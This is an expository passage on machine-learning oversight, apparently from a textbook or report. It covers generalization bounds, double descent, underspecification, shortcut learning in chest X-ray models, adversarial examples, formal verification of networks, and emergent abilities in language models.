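These results caused a stir because the best-known theory of generalization could not explain them. The theory measures the flexibility of a class of models by its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. This is the largest number of cases that models in the class can label in every possible way. Linear rules on two columns have a VC dimension of 3. They can produce all eight labellings of three points that do not lie on one line, but there are no four points for which they can produce all sixteen. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, give the main result for yes-or-no labels in this form:

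|true error − training error| ≤ C√((V + ln(1/δ))/n)

Here V is the VC dimension, n is the number of training cases and C is a fixed constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, the inequality holds for every model in the class at once. For linear rules on the lender's three features, V is 4. If C were 1, then with 10,000 customers and δ = 0.05 the two errors would differ by at most 0.026. The VC dimension of a modern network is typically much larger than the number of training cases, which makes the right-hand side greater than 1. The bound is then uninformative, because two error rates can never differ by more than 1.

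This type of bound depends only on the class of models and the number of cases, so it must be the same for true and random labels. With random labels on CIFAR-10, the training error was near 0 and the test error about 90%. Any valid bound of this type, however carefully it is calculated, must therefore allow a gap of about 90 points between training and test error, even for the network that got 85.75% of the test photographs right. Rademacher complexity, a related measure of how well a class can fit random labels, has the same problem.

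The experiment does not refute the theory. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that a guarantee that holds whatever the source of the data requires a limited class, but a model without that guarantee may still predict well. They also point out that the number of parameters is a poor measure of flexibility. The curves sin(αx) have only one parameter, α, but their VC dimension is infinite, because a large enough α makes the curve oscillate fast enough to match any labels on suitably placed points.

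An overseer can't tell from a perfect training score how well a network will do on new cases. The labels may be so noisy that even the best possible model would be wrong on 10% of new cases. A network that fits every training label would then have a training error of zero but an error of at least 10% on new cases, however much training data it had. The overseer can detect this gap only by testing the network on cases kept out of training.

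### Double descent

Textbooks long taught that as a model becomes more flexible, its error on new cases first falls, because it captures more of the pattern, and then rises, because it also fits noise. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew attention to what they called double descent, in which the error can peak around the point where the model is just large enough to fit all the training data, then fall again as the model grows, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

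Linear regression with two training cases shows why there is a peak. Suppose the features are (1, 1) and (1, 1.01) and the labels are 1 and 1.1, where the extra 0.1 is noise. With two coefficients, only one solution fits both labels exactly, and its coefficients are −9 and 10. A new case with features (1, 1.1) gets a prediction of 2, because fitting the small amount of noise exactly produces a steep slope.

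If we add a third feature that is 0 for the first case and 1 for the second, infinitely many solutions fit both labels. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, which are about 0.50, 0.50 and 0.095. For a new case with features (1, 1.1, 0), it predicts a sensible 1.05. The third coefficient fits nearly all of the noise, and it affects only cases where the third feature is not zero. Sterkenburg and colleagues report a similar analysis by Peter Bartlett and colleagues, who split the function that a large model learns into a simple part that predicts well and a spiky part that fits the noise without doing much damage.

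Some researchers dispute how general the effect is. In 2023 Alicia Curth and colleagues argued that for several classical methods, the second descent disappears if flexibility is measured by an effective number of parameters instead of the raw number. Their criticism did not cover deep learning.

### Wilson's argument

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues concluded that researchers had yet to discover a precise formal measure by which these enormous networks are simple, and they kept that conclusion in a 2021 extended version. Wilson calls this view quite mainstream but rejects its claims that harmless memorization of noise and double descent are largely phenomena of modern deep learning and that they require a new theory of generalization.

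His first argument is that simpler models do the same things. For his polynomial, he minimizes a loss of the form

L = error on the data + Σⱼ γʲwⱼ²

where wⱼ is the coefficient on xʲ and γ is greater than 1. With γ = 2, a coefficient of 1 costs 2 on x and 1,024 on x¹⁰. The polynomial can use high powers to fit noise, but if the points lie on a straight line, the line is the cheapest fit. Wilson compared a penalized polynomial of degree 15 with ordinary ones of degree 2 and degree 15 on three problems. The penalized version was as good as the others or better at every amount of training data. He calls such a preference a soft inductive bias, because it makes some solutions less favoured without ruling any out.

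Wilson also repeated part of the label experiment with a Gaussian process, a probabilistic kernel method. It fitted every training label on CIFAR-10, including the altered ones, and its accuracy on new photographs fell steadily as he altered more labels. He also reproduced double descent with a linear model on random features. He traces double descent to work by Manfred Opper and colleagues in 1989, and notes that Belkin's team had found it in random forests as well as neural networks.

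Even the 2016 paper contains evidence for his side. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues fitted kernel methods exactly to their training labels with no regularization. The test error was only 1.2% on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 90%. Together these examples are strong evidence that harmless memorization and double descent are not specific to deep networks.

### A bound that counts bits

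Wilson's second argument is that an old theorem already explains the results. It applies to a countable collection of models, each with a weight P(h) that someone fixes before seeing the data. The weights add up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model h in the collection satisfies

R ≤ R̂ + Δ√((ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ)/2n)

R is the expected loss on new cases, R̂ is the average loss on the n training cases, and Δ is the range of the loss, which is 1 for an error rate. The proof starts with a single model chosen in advance, for which the chance that R̂ understates R by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²/Δ²). Setting this bound equal to δP(h) and solving for t gives the square-root term. Since the weights P(h) add up to at most 1, the chance that the inequality fails for even one model is at most δ.

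To choose the weights, Wilson uses the length of a model's description. If a file of b bits is enough to store the model, a suitable code gives

ln 1/P(h) ≤ b ln 2 + 2 ln b

Suppose the lender uses a scorecard that adds up 20 whole-number scores, each stored in 8 bits. The scorecard takes 160 bits, so the right-hand side is 110.9 + 10.1 = 121. With δ = 0.05 and 10,000 customers, the margin is √((121 + 3)/20,000) = 0.079. The same calculation works for a network compressed to 8 million bits, or one megabyte.

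| Model | Description | Cases | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | 160 bits | 10,000 | 0.08 |
| Compressed network | 8 million bits | 1 million | 1.67 |
| Compressed network | 8 million bits | 1 billion | 0.05 |
| Any finished model on a held-out test | not needed | 10,000 | 0.01 |

The last row follows from the same formula. Someone who fixes one model before drawing the test cases can give it a weight of 1, so ln 1/P(h) is zero and the size of the model does not matter. This makes a held-out test much more useful to the lender than a bound based on training data. Even the scorecard's margin of 0.08 is too wide, because predicting repayment for everyone is wrong only about 3% of the time.

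Unlike the VC bound, this bound distinguishes true labels from random ones. A model that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten categories must contain about 166,000 bits of information, even with the best possible compression. The margin is then at least 1.07, and because an error rate can't exceed 1, the bound guarantees nothing. A network that has learned a real pattern may need far fewer bits. Wilson cites a bound by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues showing that, with at least 95% probability, a CIFAR-10 model with millions of parameters has an error of at most 16.6%.

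Researchers have since extended such bounds to language models, where the tokens in a text are not independent. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) derive a bound for models whose size and training data grow together. Larger models have a less variable loss and lose less accuracy when their parameters are stored with few bits, so the bound on the gap between their loss on training text and on new text shrinks as they grow.

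All the margins in the table assume that new cases come independently from the same source as the cases used to compute the margins. A lender that expands into another country therefore cannot apply a margin computed from its old customers to its new ones.

### What the bound leaves unexplained

Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that such bounds can give real guarantees, but not that they fully explain why networks generalize. The length of a description depends on the language it is written in, and a model with a long description in one language can have a short one in another. The bound is tight only if the models that fit the data also have short descriptions in a language chosen beforehand. Whether they do depends on the data, and the theorem does not explain why real data should meet this condition. They think that calling the preferred models "simple" makes this substantial assumption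 look like a familiar principle of method.

The explanation based on simplicity is incomplete. Wilson himself regards it as an open question why larger networks tend to compress better after training. One candidate measure of simplicity, the size of a kernel method's solution, has also predicted test error poorly. It should be small if the model is simple, but when Zhang, Bengio and colleagues preprocessed their digit data, it rose from about 220 to 390 while the test error halved.

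Experiments support the idea that networks favour simple rules. Mingard and colleagues weakened this preference by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. The altered networks still fitted all 64 training cases, but they made many more mistakes on the other 64 when the true rule was simple. When the true rule was very complex, both kinds of network did badly. This is better evidence than a correlation because the team changed the preference and observed the effect. But the team says the preference does not account for the effects of feature learning or tuning.

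Gradient descent may not be essential to this preference. Wilson cites work by Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues, who drew weights at random until a network fit its training data. These networks generalized about as well as trained ones. Wilson's explanation is that solutions that generalize well take up far more of the space of possible weights than those that generalize poorly.

An overseer can use the bound without settling this dispute, as long as the developer chose the code before seeing the training data, because a code designed afterwards can give any model a short description.

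### Equal on the test and different in use

A guarantee about a model's average error does not determine which cases it gets wrong. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They are concerned that these models may behave differently in ways that matter when they are used.

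Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on the ordinary test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. They then ran stress tests, which check behaviour the ordinary test does not cover. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A network's rank on the ordinary test gave little indication of its rank on the stress tests.

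Pairs of copies also disagreed on an average of 16% of the ordinary photographs in the test set, although their accuracies were almost identical. The average was lower, at 6.4%, for 30 copies of a larger network that shared the same pretraining.

The team found similar differences in models for medical use. Ten copies of a network that detects eye disease from photographs of the retina differed only in the random start of fine-tuning. Their performance varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. Two copies gave about equally reliable probabilities on the familiar cameras, but their reliability differed clearly on the new one. In ten copies of a skin-disease model, the team found a possible difference for only one skin type, but the evidence was weaker and the team calls it exploratory.

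Language models varied in how far they relied on stereotypes. The team pretrained BERT, an early language model, five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The team then measured how closely each model's tendency to link "she" or "he" with an occupation followed the share of women in that occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and was only weakly related to accuracy. An employer that bought one of these models based on its test score would not know how far it relied on stereotypes.

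Differences between copies of a model trained with different seeds help separate two causes of failure. If every copy fails in the same way, the training data may reward the wrong behaviour, and another seed will not help. If only some copies fail, a better model was possible with the same data, and training happened to produce a worse one. D'Amour and colleagues mostly varied only the seed, so they probably underestimated how much equally accurate models can differ.

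### Simple models have the problem too

Even a model with two parameters can be underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of an epidemic model whose parameters are the transmission rate β and the average length of infection D. Early in an epidemic, the number of infections grows at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only this difference. A transmission rate of 0.7 per day with infections lasting 2 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a transmission rate of 0.25 per day with infections lasting 20 days. But about 5% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and about 48% in the second.

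The choice of features can have the same effect in a linear model, even though convex training gives one answer for each list of features. The team built 1,000 linear scores that predict pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so practitioners keep one from each cluster, and the team varied which one. The scores did about equally well on British test subjects, but their performance varied much more on subjects from other backgrounds.

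With a fixed rule for ties, the standard procedure for building a decision tree gives the same tree every time it runs on the same table, but a small change to the table can alter the whole tree. In the earlier example, splitting 100 customers by balance lowered the impurity to 0.1350. Suppose a split by income separates 75 customers with 1 defaulter from 25 with 9. This lowers the impurity to 0.1349, so the tree splits on income first. The lender then discovers that one customer recorded as a defaulter, with a low income and a low balance, had repaid. With the record corrected, the impurity is 0.1285 for the income split and 0.1158 for the balance split, so the tree now splits on balance first, and every later split may change too. In a penalized logistic regression, correcting one label out of 10,000 would normally move the coefficients only slightly.

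### Choosing among equally good models

The statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many different but equally accurate models the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Later researchers named the set of models that perform almost as well as the best one a Rashomon set. They call it predictive multiplicity when models in the set give different predictions for the same person, and use model multiplicity for the wider phenomenon.

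Two equally accurate models can still disagree about many cases. If two yes-or-no models are each wrong about 10% of applicants, they can disagree on up to 20%, because one of them must be wrong wherever they differ. An applicant whom one model rejects and the other accepts could fairly ask why the lender used the first. The lender could train 20 copies of the model with different random seeds and send every application on which they disagree to a loan officer. Even when the copies agree, the decision may be wrong, because they all learned from the same data and may have picked up its faults.

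When many models are equally accurate, one of them may also be easier to read, fairer or less dependent on a doubtful feature, and an overseer can ask for that model without necessarily losing accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues found an example in a network that predicts kidney injury from hospital records. Its predictions depended partly on the time of day, which reflects hospital routine as well as the patient's health, and copies trained with different seeds depended on the time of day to different degrees. When the team removed the time stamps and retrained the model, it did just as well on the standard test. A simple enough model may not exist for every task, so the lender still has to look for one and test it.

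A developer could misuse the same freedom by training 50 copies, submitting the one that happens to pass an auditor's stress test, and reporting the result as if it applied to the method. The best of 50 scores is partly luck, so the auditor should test the chosen copy again on fresh cases. D'Amour and colleagues advise applying a stress-test result only to the trained model that was tested, not to its architecture or training procedure. An approval should therefore name the exact parameter file the auditor tested, and a developer that retrains the network, even on the same data, should have the new version tested.

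## What happens when inputs differ from the training data

The data a model receives in use often differs from its training data, for example because a lender expands into a new country, a hospital buys a new scanner or fraudsters change their methods. Practitioners call this distribution shift. How a model responds to it depends partly on the model's mathematical form, and for most classical methods people can work out the response in advance.

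### Beyond the edge of the table

Suppose no customer in the lender's table owed more than $2,700, and a non-student with an income of $40,000 now applies with a balance of $5,000. Logistic regression still adds 0.00574 to the sum z for each dollar above $2,700, so z reaches 17.95, which puts the chance of repayment at about one in 60 million. Nothing in the table supports such confidence, but an overseer could have foreseen it from the balance coefficient alone.

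A decision tree's prediction stays the same however far an input goes past the last cut-off for that input. If the highest cut-off for balance is $2,000, a customer who owes $5,000 gets the same prediction as an otherwise identical customer who owes $2,100. The same is true of a sum of boosted trees once the balance exceeds the highest cut-off in any of them. In a kernel method with the exponential similarity function, every similarity k(x, xᵢ) shrinks towards 0 far from the training customers, so z approaches the constant b. Any of these predictions may be wrong, but they all follow from each model's formula.

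A ReLU network is harder to predict. Far enough along any straight line from the origin, each hidden unit stays either on or off, so the output becomes linear. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves this for networks with one hidden layer and reports that in experiments the output became linear almost immediately outside the training range. For example, the network ReLU(x) + 2 × ReLU(x − 1) equals x² at 0, 1 and 2. Beyond 1 its slope is always 3, so at x = 10 it gives 28 instead of 100. In a trained network, the slope varies with direction and depends on the training data, and no single coefficient gives its value. The networks in those experiments extrapolated well when the true relationship was linear.

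Other hidden units need not behave like ReLU. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) discusses a network of GELU units, which are a smoothed version of ReLU. The network's measured output grew without limit on both sides, although a single GELU unit grows without limit on one side and flattens to zero on the other. A developer therefore has to run a network outside its training range to know what it does there.

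The lender can reduce the risk by sending every applicant with a value outside the table's range to a loan officer. That rule would catch the $5,000 balance, but not an unfamiliar combination of ordinary values. The same kind of check is almost useless for images, because every pixel lies between black and white.

### A network that could recognise the hospital

Distribution shift is especially harmful when a model relies on a pattern that holds only in its training data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls this reliance shortcut learning. The paper argues that many failures of deep learning result from it, and that it may be common to all learning systems, including animals and people.

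*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The label "pneumonia" applied to 1.2% of the 112,120 images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 34.2% of the 42,396 from Mount Sinai, and 1.0% of the 3,807 from Indiana. Mount Sinai's rate was high partly because most of its images came from portable scanners, which were used for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department. Its labels also counted images where the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

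The team started with a network of about 7 million parameters pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both. No patient from these two hospitals appeared in both the training and the test images. The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen image with pneumonia above a randomly chosen image without it, and guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

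| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on images from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on their pooled test images, much better than on either hospital's images alone. The difference comes from pooling the images. In the pooled data, 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the others came from NIH. In a random pair of one image with pneumonia and one without, the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH about 73% of the time. In another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital, and a guess is right half the time. Knowing only the hospital should therefore give an AUC of about 0.73 + 0.13 = 0.86.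 The team got 0.861 on the actual test set using only the hospital, without looking at the images.

The team trained a network to identify the hospital from the image, and it was correct for 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because when the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

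This does not prove that the pneumonia network used the patient's hospital to make its predictions, so the team drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
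| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on new images from the same two hospitals, but its performance on images from Indiana did not improve. This is strong evidence that the shortcut inflated the ordinary test score. The evidence that the shortcut made the network worse elsewhere is weaker, because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia and the uncertainty is large. In the main experiment, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest score in Indiana.

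Retraining with another random seed would probably not have helped, as it might with an underspecified model, because the training data rewarded the shortcut. Held-out images from the same hospitals could not expose the shortcut. A test at a new hospital can, but it misses shortcuts that work at every hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A network that detects the tube might do well at every hospital and still miss the untreated patients in an emergency department, who need the diagnosis most.

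The problem recurred during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, an Italian study, the comparison images for most published networks for detecting the disease came from a collection of X-rays of children aged 1 to 5. A network could score well on such data by distinguishing children from adults.

### Shortcuts with a column name

Classical models take shortcuts too. One pneumonia risk model treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. Suppose a developer trains a logistic regression on the pooled X-ray patients with a single feature, "hospital", which is 1 for Mount Sinai and 0 for NIH. Its coefficient would be about 3.76, which multiplies the predicted odds of pneumonia by 43 for Mount Sinai patients. The model would exploit the same difference as the network, but anyone reading the formula would see the large coefficient on "hospital"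 and could ask whether it belongs there.

Removing the column that records the hospital may not remove the shortcut. The make of scanner or the patient's postcode can carry much of the same information, and an auditor has to know enough about hospitals to suspect this. Designed features also don't expose a shortcut if nobody can interpret them. For example, a classifier built on Fisher vectors could respond to the metal tokens in X-ray images without anyone noticing.

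With the X-ray network, someone had to suspect that the hospital was a cause and then train a second network to test the idea. Even then, some clues are easy to overlook. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell images taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department with 100% accuracy. They saw why only when they looked through the images by hand. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

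### Small changes to many inputs

Inputs can also differ from the training data because someone has deliberately altered them. An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often too small for a person to notice, that makes a model give the wrong answer. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy showed that even a linear model can have this weakness if its inputs have enough dimensions. Earlier explanations had attributed the weakness to the supposed extreme non-linearity of deep networks.

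Suppose an attacker may change each of n inputs by at most ε. To raise a linear score as far as possible, the attacker increases every input that has a positive weight and decreases every input that has a negative one. The score then rises by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε × n × (average size of a weight)

If an attacker changes each of 10,000 inputs by 0.01 to raise the score, and the weights have an average size of 0.01, the score rises by 1. In logistic regression, that raises a predicted probability of 10% to 23%. With only ten inputs, the score rises by 0.001 and the probability stays at 10.0%. A model with ten inputs would normally have larger weights, but even if each were 0.32, which gives about the same sum of squares as in the larger model, the score would rise by only 0.03. Random noise is much less dangerous than an attack because its effects on the score mostly cancel. Random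 changes of 0.01 to all 10,000 inputs typically shift the score by about 0.01.

Not every linear model with many inputs is vulnerable. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, notes that a small change is enough to change the classification when the score is small compared with the length of the weight vector, √(w₁² + … + wₙ²). If typical cases lie far from the boundary by that measure, an attacker needs a larger change.

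The linear argument also only partly explains deep networks. It assumes that a network is nearly linear around each input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by computing exactly where a network's output bends along a straight line. The output bent significantly more often in the direction of an attack than in a random direction, the opposite of what the argument assumes. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) reviews several other explanations, including that networks rely on patterns that help distinguish the categories but that tiny changes can alter. In support of this explanation, researchers have trained working classifiers on adversarial examples alone.

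Tree ensembles, which are neither deep nor close to linear, can be more fragile than networks. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) trained seven kinds of model to tell handwritten 2s from 6s in images of 784 pixels. For 100 images that every model classified correctly, they looked for the smallest change that would cause an error. Boosted trees and random forests were the easiest to fool by all four measures of the change's size, although they were wrong on at most 0.25% of ordinary test images. The researchers could not compute the smallest change exactly for the neural network and the kernel method, so they may have overestimated the robustness of those two models. But the trees were also easier to fool than two linear models, for which the computation was exact.

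The team then trained new boosted trees on more than 11 million altered images. The new trees withstood attacks that changed a few pixels better than any other model, but they were more fragile than the original trees against attacks that made small changes to many pixels. Developers who claim that a model is robust therefore need to specify the kind of change.

An overseer should ask how many of a model's inputs an outsider can alter, as well as how deep the model is. The number can range from a few table entries for a loan applicant to every pixel for someone who uploads a photograph.

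### How robust networks were in 2026

Developers can train networks to resist small changes to images, but these networks are less accurate on ordinary images. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for some of the best such image classifiers. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a program has proved that the network gives the right answer and that no change within a set limit can alter it. The limit is the most that each pixel's brightness can change, on a scale from 0 to 255, and all pixels can change at once.

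| Test images | Largest change per pixel | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 steps | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet (200 categories) | 1 step | 41.2% | 27.8% |

For comparison, a small network without this training had reached 89% on CIFAR-10 by 2016. The certified figures are slightly low because the program ran out of time on some images that may be safe.

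Text changes by whole words, so researchers often use paraphrases instead of small numerical changes. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced one word in each sentence with a synonym, and GPT-2's prediction of the next token changed in 21% of cases. GPT-2 is a small language model from 2019, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones. A changed prediction is also not always an error, because a synonym can slightly alter the meaning.

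### Proofs over a range of inputs

A test can cover only some of the inputs a model might receive. Formal verification aims to prove that a property holds for every input in a stated range. For a linear model, this takes a few lines of arithmetic. Suppose the lender wants to know whether its logistic regression could refuse any student with a balance between $1,000 and $1,500 and an income between $30,000 and $50,000. Both coefficients are positive, so the risk is highest at a balance of $1,500 and an income of $50,000. The risk there is 6.0%, below the 10% cutoff, which proves that the model accepts every such student.

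A model is monotonic in balance if a higher balance never lowers the predicted risk when everything else stays the same. In logistic regression, the positive coefficient on balance proves this. In boosted trees, developers can enforce it during training. Whenever a tree splits on balance, the program requires the low-balance side to have the lower value, and it sets a limit between the two values that later splits on either side may not cross. Only a split on balance can separate two customers who differ only in balance, so the one who owes more never gets the lower value. Each tree is therefore monotonic, and so is their sum, even for balances far outside the training data. The constraint may reduce accuracy if the true relationship is not monotonic.

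Other questions about boosted trees can be very hard to answer. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) shows that a program can check the robustness of a single tree exactly in time proportional to the tree's size. For sums of trees, Kantchelian and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a boosted model. The puzzle is to decide whether m conditions, such as "A or not B or C", can all be true at once. For each condition they build a tree that outputs 1 if the condition is true and −m if it is false, so the sum is positive only if every condition is true. A program that could always decide quickly whether a sum of trees can be positive would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, which no known program can do.

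Verifying a tree ensemble can be hard even when every tree has only one split, according to *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024). Developers can instead train restricted kinds of ensemble that a program can verify efficiently.

ReLU networks are hard to verify for a similar reason. Within any fixed pattern of units that are on and off, the network is linear and easy to check, but 300 units could have up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, so verifiers try to avoid listing them. To see how, suppose a verifier has to prove that the output of the earlier exclusive-or network, h₁ − 2h₂, stays between 0 and 1 when both inputs can take any value between 0 and 1.

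1. The verifier bounds each unit separately. h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) lies between 0 and 2, and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) between 0 and 1.
2. It combines the bounds and finds that the output lies between −2 and 2. This is true but too loose to prove the property.
3. It splits the problem according to whether h₂ is on. If h₂ is off, x₁ + x₂ is at most 1 and the output equals x₁ + x₂, which lies between 0 and 1.
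4. If h₂ is on, x₁ + x₂ is between 1 and 2 and the output equals 2 − (x₁ + x₂), which also lies between 0 and 1. The proof is complete.

This method is called branch and bound. It works well when the first bounds are tight enough to settle most units, but in the worst case the number of splits grows exponentially.

### What verifiers can handle

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced an early verifier for ReLU networks and tested it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Each of the prototype's 45 networks has five inputs, 300 hidden units and about 13,000 parameters. Some of the original checks took days and others never finished. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers completed all 186 checks on these networks, within a limit of about two minutes per check. They proved the property in 139 checks and found counterexamples in the other 47.

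The competition included much larger networks, but size alone did not determine how hard they were:

| Networks | Parameters | Properties | Settled by the best verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 200 (the next best settled 123) |
| Traffic-sign networks with two-valued weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 36, all by counterexample |
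| VGG-16, a standard image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

The properties for VGG-16 covered changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 pixel values. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The transformers in the competition were tiny, and their creators had already removed the images that were easy to verify.

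Four verifiers found counterexamples to all 50 monotonicity properties in the competition's set for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. But the winning verifier proved all 194 properties, including some that required monotonicity, in a set for database and video-streaming networks.

No verifier can yet handle a full language model. Ladner and Althoff checked parts of models one layer at a time. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certified properties of attention, the operation that combines information across tokens, in single layers of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. In the second layer, the best method succeeded on 47.9% of the questions when the allowed change was 0.001.

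Even a valid proof covers only the property someone specified. A pneumonia network could provably give the same diagnosis after small changes in brightness and still base that diagnosis on the metal token. Nobody has a formula for "an X-ray from a different hospital", so a verifier can't check the network on all such images.

Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner was among them, with one such error. The runner-up, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, had none. An auditor can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but has no equally simple way to confirm that none exists. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues hope eventually to require every verifier to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

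## Abilities and behaviour that nobody specified

A verifier can check only properties that someone has stated. The important ones are much easier to state when a model's output has a fixed meaning, as it does in most classical models.

The lender's logistic regression returns one number, and the lender decided before training that it would estimate the probability of default. The number can be too high or too low, so the lender may refuse someone who would have repaid or lend to someone who defaults. The errors may fall more heavily on one group of customers, and a clerk may misuse the number, for example to set a salary. But the model itself can go wrong in only a few ways, and an overseer can list them before seeing any data.

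A language model returns text, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token answers, including loan advice, computer code and threats. Nobody can list the possible errors in advance, and developers learn much of what the model can do by trying it after training.

### From predicting text to following instructions

A language model is pretrained on a single task, predicting the next token. Predicting some tokens takes only grammar, but predicting others takes facts or calculation. After "27 + 35 =", a network that can add gives 62 a high probability and so has a lower loss than one that can't. Gradient descent therefore tends to strengthen any feature that helps predict some part of the text, and the model can learn to add or translate even though nobody specified those abilities.

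To generate text, a program picks a token using the network's predicted probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the network again. A user can turn many tasks into text prediction by writing the start of a document whose likely continuation is the answer. In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few solved examples before the new case. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) credits GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with popularising few-shot prompting. The method is a form of in-context learning, as in the tabular foundation models, but the examples can come from any task that can be written as text.

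Researchers have worked out how networks do some simple kinds of in-context learning. Suppose the input contains "Smith repaid" and later "Smith". One attention head, a unit that moves information between tokens, records at each position which token came before it. Another head uses that record to copy the token that followed the earlier "Smith", which is "repaid". Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found such a pair of heads in small language models that had learned to continue a repeated sequence. The ability appeared abruptly during training, at a different point for each random seed, and never appeared in some of the smallest models. When the team copied the attention patterns of a few heads into a version saved just before the jump, that version could do most of the task.

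After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model on instructions paired with good answers. They often add reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's own answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Wei and colleagues report that fine-tuning on a mixture of tasks also improves responses to instructions for tasks outside the mixture. Developers rely on this generalisation because they cannot write an example of every request.

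Deep learning also produces abilities that developers did not aim for. In April 2026 Anthropic described a "striking leap" in benchmark scores for its model Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company had not trained the model on security tasks, and its security skills arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. Anthropic restricted access so that selected organisations could first find and fix flaws in their software. In hindsight, it is unsurprising that a model good at coding is also good at finding flaws in code, but the company still had to measure how good it was.

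### The dispute over sudden abilities

The scaling formulas described earlier forecast a language model's average loss fairly well, but a particular ability may hardly affect that average. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. If the probability a model assigns to those tokens rises from 0.1 to 0.9, its average loss falls by only 0.0002.

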